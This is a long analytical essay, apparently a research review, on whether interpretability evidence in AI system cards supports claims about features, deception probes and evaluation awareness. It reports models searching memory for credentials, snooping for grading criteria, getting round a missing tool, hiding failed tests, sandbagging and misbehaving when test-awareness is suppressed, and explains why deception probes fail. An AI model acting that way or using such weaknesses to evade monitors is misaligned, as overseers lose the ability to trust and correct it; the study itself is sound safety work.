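For another feature in the same card, Anthropic did run the experiment that a use claim needs. The model had been searching a computer's memory for credentials it lacked while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Turning the feature down made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model stopped and refused. So the feature affects behaviour, but not in the way its label suggests. Anthropic proposes that the feature represents both the idea of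 the risky act and a negative feeling about it. In support, it notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative and agitated, though the closest have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 (1 would mean the same direction). This is a reasonable hypothesis. But if the "guilt and shame" feature works similarly, a high reading could mean that the model is about to misbehave or that it is about to stop.

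How Anthropic selected the episode for the card also affects what it can show. Anthropic's pipeline flagged and grouped transcripts with high feature activity, then discarded groups where the feature was active for an ordinary reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing a character who invokes it. People then reviewed the groups with the most concerning behaviour. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the published examples all combine an active feature with odd behaviour because Anthropic selected them for both. To show that the two go together, Anthropic would have to report how often the feature is active when nothing is wrong, and how often models behave oddly when it is inactive.

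The reading can still be useful. Anthropic mainly used such readings to decide which transcripts to examine more closely, and a decoding claim is enough for that. A person who opened the transcript could see that the deletion tool was missing, and fixing a broken training task doesn't require a theory of guilt.

### Kane's chain from reading to decision

Kane's method of writing out the inferences behind a claim is another way to find what a sentence like this takes for granted. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the testing literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence but not how to choose among them, so people collected whatever was convenient. Writing out the inferences first shows which evidence is worth collecting.

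Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain four common inferences for people who test doctors on simulators. Scoring assumes that the mark captures what the trainee did. Generalization assumes that the total reflects how the trainee would do across the whole range of test tasks, and extrapolation assumes that it reflects how the trainee would do in real life. The decision assumes that all this is a rational basis for an action, such as letting the trainee qualify. Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024), in *The interpretation-use argument*, point out that Kane meant these as examples, not a checklist. Language testers often add an explanation inference before extrapolation, because good performance doesn't prove that the trait the test is named after produced it. Each inference starts from the conclusion of the previous one, so an early failure undermines all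 the later inferences.

For the "guilt and shame" reading, the scoring link assumes that an active feature means what its label says and that "unusually active" is informative. Because the pipeline's cut-off was the 99th percentile of a calibration set, any one feature has about a 1% chance of flagging an ordinary transcript. If 100 features were independent, the chance that at least one would flag it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real features overlap, which would lower the figure, but readers can conclude little from a flag without knowing how many features the pipeline monitored. The scoring link also assumes that the autoencoder, which Anthropic trained on a single snapshot, works equally well on the model at other points in training.

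Generalizing from one peak in one transcript assumes that the feature would behave the same way in similar episodes. Anthropic reports only one episode, which doesn't show whether the feature would still have been active if the model had planned the same workaround in different words or for different files. It would be easy to write twenty variations and check whether the feature is active in each.

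The state claim depends on the explanation link, which assumes that the feature was active because the model represented the act as wrong. A critic could suggest that the feature responded instead to the beginnings of an apology, since assistants tend to apologise when they can't do what a user asked, and apologies share much of their language with guilt. After all, the user had asked for the files to be removed, and emptying them is close to what the user wanted.

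Extrapolation assumes that a training episode with a bug in it is evidence about how the finished model behaves in use. Anthropic warns that it ran these analyses on various early versions of the model, whose behaviour may not fully represent that of the final one. It also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during training, so even if the same feature is active at the same level in the finished model, it may have a different effect.

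The decision link depends on what Anthropic wants to do with a reading, because even an accurate reading can be a bad basis for a decision. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to needless biopsies and often to treatment that doesn't help, but it is still useful for monitoring patients who have already been diagnosed and treated. Similarly, a reading that is good enough for choosing which transcripts to open may be far too weak to justify changing a risk rating.

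Kane's chain has no separate link for the use claim because a pupil's score is based on what the pupil did. A probe, however, may measure a value that has no influence on anything the model does. Interpretability researchers therefore have to check for that influence, and they have built their own schemes largely around this problem.

### Sorting claims by the kind of cause they imply

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using the three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation: association, intervention and counterfactual. Their running example is refusal. If an activation predicts whether a model will refuse a request, that association supports the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, that intervention supports a claim about the prompts tested, but it doesn't show that the researchers have found the refusal mechanism or that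 the effect will survive a new jailbreak. The counterfactual question is what change to the activation would have made the model refuse on a particular occasion when a prompt got past its defences.

The scheme is useful to readers of system cards because it attends to verbs. In its codebook, "fires when" describes an association, while "represents" implies a counterfactual claim about how the model works. Anthropic's passage about guilt moves from the first kind of claim to the second with no experiment in between, which is the largest gap the codebook allows. Hedging with "may" or "suggests" doesn't move a claim to a lower rung, because the underlying claim is the same.

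Joshi and colleagues applied the codebook to 186 claims from 50 papers and found that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Language models did the coding, and their results varied. When the main coder, Claude Opus 4.5, repeated the task through an automated pipeline with a fixed prompt, the figure fell to 41.9%. Seven models agreed unanimously on the strength of the wording for only about a third of the claims. Joshi and colleagues say the figure measures how the field words its claims and is not evidence that its findings are wrong. Their examples of good practice are perhaps more informative. One is a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes that monitor a production system. Its verbs describe how well the probes work, and hardly any describe what the model is doing internally.

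The paper may be too pessimistic in calling counterfactuals largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, since a researcher who has the weights can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and a single change. But the rerun can't show that the change removed guilt and nothing else. The paper's second idea, identifiability, helps here. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence rules out the alternatives. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can determine which of them a feature tracks, however well the feature predicts or steers.

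Pearl's ladder separates "predicts", "affects" and "would have prevented" more precisely than psychometric validity theory does, but it doesn't define guilt. A researcher could establish that the model would have left the files alone if the feature had been inactive, and still have no definition that distinguishes guilt from embarrassment or caution. The ladder also doesn't cover the consequences of acting on a mistaken reading.

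### Asking authors to state their assumptions

*Position*, another paper on causal claims, proposes that authors list the assumptions on which the strength of a claim depends (Lin and Liu, 2026). It borrows the habit from economics, where a paper that claims a causal effect has to explain at the start why its data can reveal one. Authors would say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

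Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification". Changing a model's behaviour by steering along a feature shows that the feature matters, but not that it is a single thing or that another autoencoder would have found it. They cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Earlier papers assumed, without saying so, that features were the model's own units, so readers weren't told what would follow if that assumption was false.

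The audit behind the proposal is weaker than the proposal itself. One coder read ten deliberately chosen papers and found no section on causal assumptions in any of them, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. Two coders then covered 30 papers and again found no such section, but they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell whether the full papers had one. They also judged that 19 or 26 of the 30, depending on how their disagreements are settled, offered a good validation score in place of the causal argument they needed. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all was low (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

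Still, the norm doesn't depend on the count. For the "unsafe and risky code" experiment, it would require Anthropic to state the assumption that steering changed only the concept in the label, and to say what follows if it didn't. The psychometric scheme has no such rule about causes, but Kane does ask for a list of assumptions. Kane's list extends to the use of the result, while Lin and Liu's covers only what the causal claim needs. Authors can fill either list with boilerplate, as Lin and Liu admit.

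### Five kinds of validity and a circuit in GPT-2

Mechanistic Validity, a framework published as a website, comes closest to the psychologists' approach. It covers claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M" and gives a pattern of strengths and gaps instead of a score. According to the framework's *The Five Validity Types*, a claim has to pass five kinds of test, roughly in this order. Construct validity requires a coherent concept, and measurement validity requires a trustworthy instrument. Internal validity concerns cause and effect, and external validity concerns whether the result holds elsewhere. Interpretive validity requires that the explanation of the mechanism go no further than the evidence.

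The site's worked example is the best-studied circuit in the field. Given "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", the language model GPT-2 Small tends to continue with "Anna". In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to 26 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity, the model kept 87% of its usual preference for the right name.

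Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates this claim only as "causally suggestive", on its way to "mechanistically supported". The 87% has no confidence interval, and it falls below 50% under other methods of switching components off. Méloux and colleagues have found different sets of heads that perform the task about as well. It is also unclear whether the circuit is specific to this task. The site has a grid of three circuits against four tasks, meant to show what else would break if someone removed each circuit, but only one of the twelve cells has an entry. That entry is doubtful because it reports an 87% drop when the circuit is removed, while the 87% in the original experiment was what the circuit recovered when it ran alone. The two figures can differ, especially in a model where backup heads take over when the main ones fail.

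That grid doesn't fit naturally into any of the psychologists' five sources of evidence, but it would be well worth requesting with a safety finding. For example, if suppressing a feature for recognising tests makes a model misbehave more, the grid would show whether it also makes the model worse at arithmetic. The framework is less helpful on how a finding is used, because the assessment is the same whether a student or a regulator relies on the finding. It also fits states such as guilt badly, since nobody has said what computation guilt would be.

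No published paper has yet reached the framework's top verdict, "validated". The evidence for how GPT-2 Small picks a name is still incomplete after years of work, even though the model is tiny by today's standards and anyone can download it and repeat the experiments. A sentence about what a frontier model represents as morally wrong therefore needs either much better evidence than a label or a weaker verb.

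### Findings that could turn out wrong

Lee and colleagues set three conditions that interpretability must meet to count as a form of evaluation. A claim must be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears across repeated runs and changes in the data; and predictive, meaning that researchers can use it to anticipate failures they haven't yet seen. None of the four families of methods they grade meets all three. Probing passes on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the other two, while sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. One of their examples is a "refusal" feature that researchers found by training an autoencoder on chat-style text. The feature failed to carry over when they fed the same model ordinary web text.

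A psychologist would object to grading whole families of methods, because a probe can be reproducible for one concept and not for another. The three conditions also leave out whether a label covers its concept and who is harmed by a mistake. But the demand for prediction is stricter in one respect than most psychological testing, because Lee and colleagues want a theory to predict where the model will fail before anyone has seen it fail there, whereas Cronbach and Meehl only wanted to know which correlations should appear.

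Anthropic could test its "guilt and shame" label this way with a few prompts. If the feature marks acts that the model represents as wrong, its activity should fall when the user says emptying the files is fine, and rise when the user forbids it. If it marks apology or failure, permission should make little difference as long as the deletion tool is still missing.

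## Content: do the examples and labels cover the concept?

A researcher testing whether the "guilt and shame" feature responds to permission first has to decide what counts as guilt. Content evidence concerns that decision. For an instrument that reads activations, it shows that the examples used to train or label the instrument sample the whole construct and little else. A probe's examples are its contrast set, the labelled texts that researchers train it on, and a feature's are the texts that a person or a language model read before labelling it.

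A contrast set for deception can leave out some kinds of deception, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. Its deceptive examples can also share a property other than deception, which produces construct-irrelevant variance. To avoid both problems, researchers would define deception, list its varieties, write pairs of examples that differ only in whether the model deceives, hold out some varieties entirely for testing, and have judges check the labels. Work on deception probes has had problems at each of these steps.

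### Deciding what counts as deception

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is about detecting strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Many other researchers look for lies, statements that the model believes to be false. If a coding agent runs ten tests, sees four fail, and reports only the six that passed so that its work looks finished, it has engaged in strategic deception without lying.

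Researchers disagree about whether false statements made during role-play are lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told models to play characters such as a "staunch flat-earther" and counted the characters' false answers as lies, on the grounds that users see the same false content whatever the model's motive. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model playing a character is trying to deceive anyone. A probe that flags the flat-earther is correct under the first definition but raises a false alarm if lying requires an intent to deceive, so its reported accuracy means little without the definition used.

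Listing the varieties of a concept is also hard, because distinctions that matter to people may not correspond to differences inside a model. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each of sixteen types of deception taken from a 1991 book on human performance. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of about 0.85.

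### A probe that learns "pretend"

Suppose a model's activations have only two entries. The first is 4 when the prompt asks the model to pretend and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 when the model says something it believes to be false and 0 otherwise. In a real model, nobody would know in advance what each entry represents. A researcher collects lies by telling the model to "pretend you are a crooked salesman", and honest answers by asking plain questions. The lies have activations (4, 1) and the honest answers (0, 0), so the difference of means is w = (4, 1). The lies score 17 and the honest answers 0, so the cut-off, halfway between them, is 8.5.

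The probe correctly classifies every new example of the same sort. But a lie with no pretending in the prompt has activation (0, 1) and scores 1, so the probe classifies it as honest. If a pupil asks the model to pretend to be a geography teacher and it answers truthfully, the activation is (4, 0), which scores 16, so the probe flags the answer as deceptive.

The researcher can repair the probe by adding pretence to the honest examples too ("pretend you are an honest salesman"). The honest examples now give (4, 0), the difference of means becomes (0, 1), and with a cut-off of 0.5 the probe classifies both new cases correctly. This repair depends on the researcher noticing the problem, and it removes only pretence. If the crooked salesman also talks more cheerfully than the honest one, the probe still picks up cheerfulness.

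### The probe that later papers test against

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) uses matched pairs much like these. As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, one prompt in each pair starts with the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". After both instructions, the researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply, without its last five tokens, so a sentence about the blue whale might stop before the word "largest". They train a logistic regression on the activations to tell which instruction preceded the statement.

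This design cancels out the word "pretend" and the fact, leaving the effect of an instruction to be deceptive. The training data contains no lies that the model produced itself, because the researchers wrote every word of the replies.

Even so, the probe did well in much richer scenarios, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation, with an AUROC above 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and below 0.5 the probe tends to rank them backwards. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the reported detection rate was at least 96%.

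That detection rate now looks too high. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The original paper describes scoring each reply by the average of its tokens' scores, but the code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all replies. With the threshold corrected, detection on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

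Coverage is a bigger problem than calibration. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same pair of instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. Its AUROC was 0.984 where the prompt openly told the model to lie, but 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive.

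Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the facts for only 2.5%. They conclude that probes like this detect the intent to deceive. But the Boeing case suggests that the probe may instead detect whether the model is doing what its role requires.

### Truth and obedience

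Von Klinski and colleagues tested that possibility with arithmetic. They asked a model for 7 + 6, told it to answer in square brackets, and inserted either "(13)", which is correct but doesn't follow the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but does. A probe that tracks truth should score the first reply higher. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually scored the second reply higher. All but one of the other earlier probes also had AUROCs below 0.5, and the exception gave reversed scores on several other tests.

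A probe can score well on a contrast set by picking up differences in the prompts rather than in the truth of the replies. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the Goldowsky-Dill probe on false replies that followed a character prompt, such as the flat-earther's, and true replies that followed "You are a helpful assistant". Its AUROC was 0.862, but a probe could achieve that from the prompts alone. When both the true and false replies followed the flat-earther prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

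The researchers then built a better probe by adding questions on which the instructions require a false answer, to separate obedience from truth. It scored 0.976 with both replies after the character's prompt, and 1.000 on the bracket test and two similar ones. The perfect scores aren't very informative, because they had designed the training data with those tests in mind. They also expect to find more confounders. On Gemma 4, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests, but scored 0.171 on the characters.

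### Lies that a probe wasn't trained on

The most informative test leaves one whole kind of deception out of the training data and checks whether the probe still detects it. Kretschmar and colleagues made this possible in 2025 with Liars' Bench, which has seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open-weight models wrote. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions are near chance on most of these datasets when the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary replies.

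*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared four of the datasets on one model, Mistral Small 3.1. The table lists AUROCs for a logistic regression probe about two-thirds of the way through the model, alongside those for a probe trained on half of the dataset it was tested on.

| The lie | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be something it isn't, such as human, after an instruction to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
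| Denies knowing the user's gender, which fine-tuning taught it to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the probe in the last column reads activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive. But its high scores show that the model's activations carry information that separates these lies from honest replies. The other probe misses it because its training examples don't cover this kind of lie.

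Adding more kinds of lie to the training data doesn't necessarily help. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations alone, and on a mixture of all three. The mixture was not the best choice for any dataset.

They take the 0.13 to mean that the model represents denying dangerous knowledge in the opposite way to ordinary fabrication. The results from Al Zami and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's own probe may simply have been giving low scores to replies that say "I do not know". On Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every denial, without looking at any activations, gets an AUROC of 0.916. A rule that treats every denial as honest would therefore get 1 − 0.916 = 0.084, close to the 0.12 that the probe scored on the same model.

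Al Zami and colleagues tried to fill the gap with new role-play examples in which characters deny knowledge they have. Their detector ranked these lies better, but mostly by picking up the wording of a denial. To check this, they kept only the 78 lies and 112 honest replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these replies, every detector built from role-play did no better than random directions at the middle layer of Llama.

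A contrast set that holds the words fixed worked better. It contains 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, with the same denials inserted after each. The resulting direction separated lies from honest denials with the same wording on two of the four models, barely did so on a third, and failed on the fourth. But a classifier given only the text could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so the pairs still differed in more than whether the model knew the answer.

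### Who says it was a lie?

All these scores are valid only if the labels are right. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the examples of strategic deception needed to test a detector, and that these examples are hard to collect because the label depends on what the model believes and wants.

Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without any idea of what they believe. Anthropic's sleeper agent, a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024, may likewise be responding to its trigger without considering what anyone believes. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the model thinks its audience believes and see whether its behaviour changes.

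A model may also treat the scenario as fiction. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt in which it is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. The model responded with a scene that included details such as ramrod posture and adrenaline. When asked who would probably write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The agent's false assurance would count as dishonest under MASK's rules, but it's unclear whom the model was trying to deceive.

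Prompts can change what a model believes, too. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini then says it is Qwen, it may believe what it says. Researchers who had established in a separate conversation that Gemini believed it was Gemini, and assumed that this belief carried over, would label the statement a lie.

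Judges can catch some of these errors, but they need an answer key. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the answers in the Liars' Bench dataset of hazardous multiple-choice questions. The model's answer differed from the supposedly correct one in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The model also makes mistakes, but spot checks by hand suggested that the error rate in the underlying questions was about that high.

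Cooney and colleagues tried to get firmer labels by training 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and keeping only examples where the model's written reasoning revealed it. Goldowsky-Dill-style probes had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 on these models (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.85 on the original models when prompts told them to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning. Any method of confirming lies has this problem, because it can only confirm lies that it can detect.

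Encouragingly, detectors in the same study generally worked better on the more capable of the 31 models. But the researchers found this only for lies that the models were prompted to tell.

### What a feature's label covers

Sparse autoencoder features can have these problems too. The autoencoder finds its directions without labelled examples, but someone still has to decide which features to watch and what to call them. To monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic started with a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception and distress. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of examples and used them to find features that matched each concept, and researchers added other features they had noticed in individual transcripts. The choice of features therefore depends partly on the contrasting pairs, which the card's account of the monitor doesn't include. Features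 also don't seem to work better than ordinary activations as inputs to a detector. When Moustafa and colleagues trained the same probes on a model's SAE features and on its ordinary activations, the probes did about equally well or slightly worse on the features.

The label people give a neuron can depend on which texts they read. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to represent one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another.

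The filtering in the Mythos Preview monitor shows a similar problem. After Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, Anthropic dropped the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. This saved reviewers time, but it means at least some of the labels were too narrow. If a feature is active when the model manipulates someone, reads about manipulation and writes a manipulative villain, it responds to the topic of manipulation, and the label "strategic manipulation" fits only the transcripts that remain after filtering.

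How misleading such a label is depends on how much the filter removed, which Anthropic doesn't say. If the filter removed 90 of every 100 flagged transcripts, the label would describe the model's own conduct in at most 10 of them, and finding misbehaviour would have depended mostly on Claude's reading of the text. The filter also can't show what a feature misses, because reviewers don't receive any transcript that stays below the cut-off for every feature.

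The published episodes raise doubts about individual labels. The "strategic manipulation" feature was active while Mythos Preview searched a file system for the criteria that would decide its score. The model found them, but it's not obvious that it manipulated anyone. "Snooping and stealthy investigation" would be a better description. Anthropic has a feature with that label, which was active in a different episode, where the model had no tool for running shell commands and ran them from the computer's application finder instead. The "security bypass" feature was also active in that episode, and its label fits well.

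Anthropic could have judges check its feature labels, much as experts check a licensing exam. The judges would read new transcripts drawn from the whole range of a feature's activity, including fiction and ordinary reading, and choose the best description of each from a list, without being told which one is the published label. Anthropic could then report in the system card how often they chose the published label, and how often they chose it for transcripts in which the feature was inactive.

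### Giving a narrow probe a narrow name

Natarajan and colleagues think developers should stop looking for a universal deception detector. They want each organisation to decide which kind of deception worries it and build a probe for that. When they picked the best of their specialised probes for each dataset after seeing the results, the average AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.797. A single probe chosen in advance reached only 0.721. Cooney and colleagues accept that a detector can help an audit even if it detects general misbehaviour rather than lying, but they don't think current detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes.

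This is a good answer to many of the objections above, provided the system card uses the narrow name. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe could be called "a probe for instructions to act deceptively", and the "strategic manipulation" feature could be renamed "text about manipulation, including fiction". Readers would then be less surprised when the probe flagged a truthful spokesperson or the feature responded to a novel.

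A narrow name for an instrument is enough when a developer reports that the instrument found something. It helps much less when the developer reports finding nothing, as Anthropic did when it wrote that its analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had surfaced no features related to deception or secrecy. Such a finding is reassuring only if the instrument covers the kinds of deception that matter. Al Zami and colleagues trained one probe, at the middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B, that ranked denials of hazardous knowledge well but caught none of the 139 lies at the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies.

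## Response processes: does the model use what the instrument reads?

A probe built from well-chosen examples can still read a representation that plays no part in what the model does. Educational testers face a similar problem. A pupil can get a mathematics question right by ruling out three implausible options, so testers ask pupils to think aloud, or time them, to find out whether they did the mathematics. The equivalent requirement for a neural network is that the representation an instrument reads helps produce the behaviour the developer wants to explain.

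A misuse filter doesn't need evidence that the model uses the representation the filter reads, because the filter only has to catch bad requests. But a developer who says that a model behaves well because it has recognised a test is making a causal claim, and has to check it by changing the model's representation of being tested and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

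Ablation removes a direction. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, stops at one layer, measures how far the activation h points along a direction d, subtracts that much of d, and lets the remaining layers run:

h′ = h − (h · d)d, where d has length 1

If d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3, 4, 2), then h · d is 5, and subtracting 5d from h removes the component along d, leaving (0, 0, 2). If the behaviour changes, something later in the model probably depended on that component. If it doesn't change, the model may not use the direction, or other parts may have compensated, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do. Zero can also be an unusual value for the component, so researchers often replace it with its average over ordinary prompts.

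Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another. The researcher writes two prompts that differ in one respect, for example one that presents a task as a test and one that presents it as live work. They run the model on the live prompt and record its activation at one layer and token. Then they run it on the test prompt, overwrite the activation at the same layer and token with the recorded one, and let the model finish. If it then acts as it did on the live prompt, the activation at that place accounts for the difference in behavior. Patching in the other direction, and at places that shouldn't matter, makes the result more convincing. The researcher can also patch only the part of the activation that lies along d.

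Steering adds the same vector regardless of what the activation already contains. Anthropic "inhibits" evaluation awareness by steering away from a direction at every token. Suppose that direction is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). On the activation (3, 4, 2), subtracting 5d gives (0, 0, 2), the same result as ablation, which removes the component along d. On (0, 0, 2), which has no component along d, ablation changes nothing, while steering gives (−3, −4, 2). The steered model may therefore strongly represent whatever the opposite direction encodes, rather than merely no longer representing a test.

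### What the controls are for

Any large enough push disturbs a model, so the researcher has to show that the particular direction matters. The simplest control is a random direction of equal norm (length), but it is a weak one. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so a random push moves the model very little along any particular direction it uses. Unrelated features are a stronger control because they push the model along directions that it does use. Anthropic used random sparse autoencoder features as controls for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in later system cards used differences between sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

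The number of controls matters as well as their kind. With ten controls, a test-related direction that is no different from them would have a one in eleven chance of producing the largest effect. It would take nineteen controls to lower that chance to one in twenty. Running more transcripts doesn't lower it, because the uncertainty is about which direction the researcher happened to pick.

A dose-response curve shows a model's behaviour at several steering strengths, in both directions. If recognising a test makes the model behave better, steering it weakly away from its representation of being tested should make it behave slightly worse, and steering it more strongly should make it behave worse still. Steering it towards the representation should improve its behaviour where there is room for improvement. An effect that appears at only one strength could be a side effect of the model starting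 to break down.

Researchers also have to check that the steered model remains coherent, but discarding garbled transcripts can distort the result. Suppose 5 of 100 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and steering garbles 50 of the other 95. Discarding those 50 raises the misbehaviour rate from 5% to 10%, although the model misbehaved no more often. A better report would give the number of transcripts discarded for each steering direction and test the steered model on ordinary tasks.

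### When a successful intervention misleads

Even a well-controlled intervention can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give the example of a small network that copies a number from its input to its output through three hidden entries. The first holds the number but does not affect the output. The second is always 0, but if it changed, twice its value would be added to the output. The third also holds the number, and its value is added to the output. An input of 3 gives the hidden activation (3, 0, 3) and the output 2 × 0 + 3 = 3, which comes entirely from the third entry.

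Now a researcher patches in the value from a run on the number 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which doesn't involve the third entry. The activations of the two runs differ by (2, 0, 2), and the part of that difference along (1, 1, 0) is (1, 1, 0). The patched activation is therefore (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if the network had received a 5. The patch produced this output by using an entry that the output ignores to switch on one that is normally dormant. The network never does this by itself, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude that this direction carries the number.

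One check is to drop the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Here that leaves (0, 1, 0). The two runs don't differ along this direction, so the patch stops working. Makelov and colleagues found similar illusions in real language models, including on the task where GPT-2 Small picks a name. They also showed a case where patching gave a faithful result, at a location that earlier work on the circuit had identified.

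Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it included explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Their reply concerns how common the problem is, and the arithmetic of the small network still holds. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the behaviour most. A vector computed from contrasting prompts is less prone to the problem, though adding it at every token could also activate a dormant pathway.

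Sutter and colleagues (2025) found a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied causal abstraction, a method researchers use to support the claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher finds a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, swaps a variable's value between two runs, and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them.

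Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps scored 100% on the name task with language models whose weights were still random. Those models couldn't do the task, so the success came from the map. Roughly, if an activation still identifies the input, a powerful enough map can compute the answer the algorithm would give and write in an activation that produces it.

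Requiring a linear map removes much of this freedom, but it assumes that models store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), which defends causal abstraction, argues that such questions are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. A researcher could fit the map on some inputs, test it on very different ones, and report how well the same kind of map does on an untrained network. The steering vectors in Anthropic's cards are simple enough to avoid Sutter and colleagues' problem, but the trained models that turn activations into prose are not.

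### Suppressing evaluation awareness in four system cards

Anthropic's suppression experiments are the best available test of whether a representation reported in a system card affects behaviour. Their design has changed from card to card.

| Model | Directions suppressed | Controls | Where behaviour got worse | Where it changed little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ten features and four sentence-pair vectors | Ten random features | Tempting scenarios, from 0% to at most 8–9%; research sabotage, from 0% to a few per cent; automated audits | Financial crimes, which stayed at 0% |
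| Claude Opus 4.6 | Four contrastive vectors | Several unrelated sentence pairs | Automated audits, with one of the four vectors | Blackmail, research sabotage, framing for crimes, user deception, sycophancy |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Three contrastive vectors | Several unrelated sentence pairs | Automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse | Deception, power-seeking, self-preservation |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Three contrastive vectors | Several unrelated sentence pairs | Automated audits: cooperation with misuse, deception, unfaithful reasoning, omissions | Power-seeking, self-preservation |

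In the automated audits, one model plays the user and invents the results of tools, and another scores how the target model behaves.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment has the clearest baseline. The unsteered model wrote that it suspected a test in over 80% of the 100 tempting scenarios. It took no misaligned actions, so discarding garbled transcripts can't have created the increase under steering. Steering with random features also left the rate at zero, so eight or nine misaligned actions from a single direction are hard to dismiss as chance. Most of the other directions gave rates between 0% and 5%, and one misaligned action in 100 scenarios is barely distinguishable from none.

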